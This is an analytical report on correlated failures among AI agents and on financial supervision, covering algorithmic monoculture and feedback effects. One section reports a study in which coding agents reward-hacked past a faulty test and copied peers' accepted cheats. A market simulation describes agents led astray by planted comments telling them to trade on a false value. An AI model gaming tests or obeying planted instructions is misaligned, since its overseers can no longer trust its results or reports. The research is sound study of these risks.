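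If each of *N* = 1,000 agents has a *p* = 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail each day, whatever the correlation *r* between their failures. If *r* is 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 30 failures would be extremely rare. If *r* is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 55. For example, about 307 agents could fail together on one day in 31, with none failing on the other days. Each firm would still see its own agent fail about once in a hundred days.

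The same formula shows how many independent agents would be equally reliable as a group:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

A thousand agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same calculation to a simulated market in which agents bet on the answers to questions. Ten agents running the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone.

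### A simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) argues that buying agents from different companies may not reduce the correlation much if the agents run on highly capable models.

The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They calculated how each model's orders depended on the price gap and excluded that part, because trading on the gap pushes the price towards the true value. They then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

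Pairs of models with higher average capability matched more closely. Average capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 48% of the variation in how closely pairs matched when capability was measured one way and 58% when it was measured another way, but the effect of sharing a company was not statistically significant. Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies behave more alike than two weak models from the same company.

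They also calculated how much an investor could gain by averaging many models. The leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even a very large number of them would reduce the standard deviation by only about 31%.

The finding about companies is less secure than the finding about capability. The paper's list of models has two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven would contain only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, did find one. It compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from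 the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, which supports the main claim of Ross and colleagues.

Models can also behave alike without making the same error. Ross and colleagues set aside only the response to the price gap, so two models that both reacted sensibly to a price trend would still look correlated. They acknowledge that some of the remaining behaviour may be well reasoned.

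The researchers simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds to see how correlated behaviour affects prices. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which placed random orders. The price rose when agents bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more than they bought.

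When the language models had accurate information, their agreement helped keep the price close to the true value, and the gap between the two shrank as the models' share of the market grew. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Prices now strayed further from the true value as the models' share grew. In markets of only language models, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. When the comments were false rather than neutral, the share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

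This is a common-cause failure in which the agents shared both a model and bad information. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because each simulated market used only one model. The comments also contained instructions to trade on the lower value, so the agents failed partly because they followed bad advice. Agents built on different models might have done just as badly if they had all read the same comments.

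### Are better models riskier?

A rise in correlation is not enough to establish the title's claim, because better models should also make fewer mistakes. If a new model cut the failure rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.5% but raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of failures would fall from ten to five, and the standard deviation would fall from about 55 to 50. The correlation would have to double to 0.6 to bring the standard deviation back to about 55. Ross and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on which effect is larger, but they show only that correlation rises with capability.

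Real markets also differ from the simulation in ways that could make the problem better or worse. The true value of a company is unknown and partly depends on what traders do. Assets affect one another, buyers can disappear in a panic, firms that lose money change their strategies or shut their agents down, and exchanges can halt trading. The researchers did not test whether the effect persists as the number of agents grows. Their strongest model, Sonnet 4.6, was well behind the best available by late 2026.

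It is also unclear how much real trading such agents do. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in finance said their organisations were using AI agents, more than half of them only in trials. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), which reports the survey, lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses. The simulation is therefore best read as showing that agents which perform well separately can destabilise a market together, not how likely they are to do so.

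### Shared algorithms in hiring and lending

Most research on common causes concerns "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same or very similar algorithms to make decisions. A shared algorithm can do harm without any sudden fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list if both use it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list.

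Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's new employee is then:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
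|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | $62,070 | $61,440 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,830 | $61,790 |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each gets $61,790, less than the $62,070 each would get if both relied on recruiters. The firm that hires later takes the next name on a list its rival has already used, and loses the benefit of an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two plausible conditions, some level of accuracy always produces this outcome. The loss in this example is under half a percent, but neither firm would discover it by comparing the algorithm with its own recruiters.

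For applicants, the worry is that every firm will reject the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly refused by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 20.

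Bommasani and colleagues tested the idea on German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples, with some exceptions. The two sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the difference. A check for racial disparities could also miss these failures, because they were concentrated more on particular individuals than on racial groups.

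Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In one test on photographs, models built on the same base model shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the base model's much broader training data may have kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

Whether retraining helps depends on why the models fail. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by chance during training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Training several models on the same data with different random choices can reduce the overlap in chance errors, but it can't supply missing information. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group.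 All the models trained on that sample might then reject the group. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%.

### Evidence of weaker effects

Some researchers doubt that monoculture is a serious problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if firms have a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms that use the same ranking can't all hire the top person, so the runner-up gets the next job. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two papers don't come from opposing camps. Hedden and Raghavan still accept that several independent algorithms can gather more information than one of equal quality. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical model of a hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave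 risk to overall welfare.

The argument about jobs applies only partly to lending and trading, because a bank can refuse a loan without giving the money to another applicant, and a thousand trading agents can all lose money on the same day.

Other researchers question how strongly models' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But errors can also be correlated because some events are hard for anyone to predict. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared any information.

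In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative, once they accounted for some questions being harder than others. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard rather than show up as excess agreement. When the researchers examined only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models for comparison.

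Language models make many of the same mistakes, but it is still unclear how many come from shared training and how many from hard questions. A financial supervisor has to worry about both, because losses coincide either way, but the distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. A firm that switches to another company's model may avoid mistakes caused by shared training, but it won't avoid mistakes on questions that are hard for every model.

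### Cheating that spreads between agents

Contagion is easier to test because a researcher can change only what an agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

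Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that followed the rules could submit honest code that failed the faulty test or report the problem. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

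In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic system had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The shared instructions were therefore a common cause of the cheating, which then spread further by contagion.

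Rejecting a cheat did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission, but the code also showed them a method that passed. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

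Warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already labelled it "accepted". Engineers could therefore reduce the risk by withholding that label until the code has passed hidden tests.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

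Copying also depended on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models within a team might therefore slow the spread, although Vaid did not test this. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

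Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents picked up bad behaviour from each other or already shared a tendency towards it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through a group of OpenAI agents that used a message board, but notes that it isn't clear how strong the effect was. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on DseWiki also exchanged messages, but that doesn't prove that one agent changed another's behaviour.

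### Programs that react to one another

Feedback between systems can cause a failure even if none of them is faulty and none copies another. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Ross and colleagues. It involved conventional trading programs, long before companies used language models.

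US regulators later reconstructed the event from trading records. One investor's program was selling a very large number of stock-index futures, at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

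The selling program and the fast traders followed quite different rules, and the danger came from how these rules interacted. Ross and colleagues instead attribute the crash to algorithms with similar rules. Testing the selling program on an old recording of the market would have missed the interaction, because the trading volume in a recording doesn't respond to new sales.

Pricing software at German petrol stations is a slower example, also without language models. It became widely available there in 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that in local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations had adopted it. If a station's software learned that rivals would quickly match any price cut, the station had little to gain from cutting prices.

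The Flash Crash had a start and an end, but higher fuel prices are ongoing, and each driver pays a little more on every visit. A station owner would also see the higher margin as evidence that the software worked. Both are systemic failures by the definition used for the noon breakdown, but only the crash would look like an incident to the people involved.

### Which records would show the difference

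An investigator who sees only a rise in failures can't tell which mechanism is responsible. Each one leaves different evidence.

| Mechanism | Records an investigator needs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The model, version and data sources behind each system, and the time of each failure | Systems that have no contact fail soon after the same update, or on the same input |
| Contagion | What each system read from the others, and when | Failures follow the connections between systems, one after another |
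| Feedback | Every participant's actions in order, with the prices or signals that each one saw | Each action changes what the others do next, and the failure disappears when a system runs alone |

Engineers can then test the explanation by replacing the shared model in some systems, hiding other agents' messages from some of them, or running the programs against a simulated market that responds to their orders. All three tests would be useful after a large failure, because mechanisms can combine. For example, a false news report might first cause many trading agents to sell, and the falling price might then cause others to sell too.

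No single firm has most of these records. A bank knows which supplier it pays but may not know which model the supplier uses, let alone which models its competitors use. German fuel stations have to report their prices to a public authority, so the economists had excellent price records. But nobody published a list of which stations used pricing software, so the economists had to infer this from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

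### What financial supervisors monitor and can order

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its decisions are not binding, according to the notice in its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), so it cannot give orders to a bank.

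That report is mainly about what authorities should measure. According to the FSB (2025), it offers direct and indirect indicators of how financial firms use AI, and examines their reliance on a few important suppliers. Authorities should consider how critical a supplier's service is, how many firms depend on it and how easily they could replace it. These indicators could help authorities identify a possible common cause before it leads to a failure. They are much less useful for judging whether agents from different suppliers would act alike. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's admission that market correlations are among the risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because authorities have too little data.

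In October 2026 the FSB published 12 recommended practices for financial firms. Four concern boards and senior managers, and eight cover managing AI systems from their introduction to their retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In its June draft, the FSB had suggested that firms might treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped this and warned that agents do not reason like people. The practices should help a bank control its own agents, but they give its board no way to know whether a thousand other firms' agents will sell at the same moment.

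In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, urged firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He was mainly discussing cyberattacks. He warned that dependence on a handful of technology companies could also undermine confidence in the whole market, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

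In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs and notify their supervisor, who can demand a description of their strategies and limits. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and requires banks to add up small incidents with the same cause. European supervisors can inspect the most critical technology suppliers and recommend changes. As a last resort, national supervisors can order a bank to stop using a supplier until the supplier has dealt with the risk.

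These powers are strongest against common causes and fast feedback. A supervisor with a complete register could see that 40 banks depended on one supplier, and exchanges can interrupt a crash. Since 2010, US exchanges have introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly, and they halt the whole market if a leading share index falls by 7%. A pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but it wouldn't have helped German drivers, because fuel prices rose gradually. It also wouldn't remove a bad example from a record that trading agents share.

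Ross and colleagues propose checking the correlation between models directly, as well as testing each model. A supervisor could give many firms' agents the same invented market events, including false news, and compare their orders. Firms might object to revealing their strategies, but the supervisor could keep the orders confidential and publish only the overall correlation. Jo and colleagues' results suggest including very different systems in the comparison, such as older trading programs and human traders. Without them, the supervisor could mistake a blind spot shared by all the language models for an unusually hard market.
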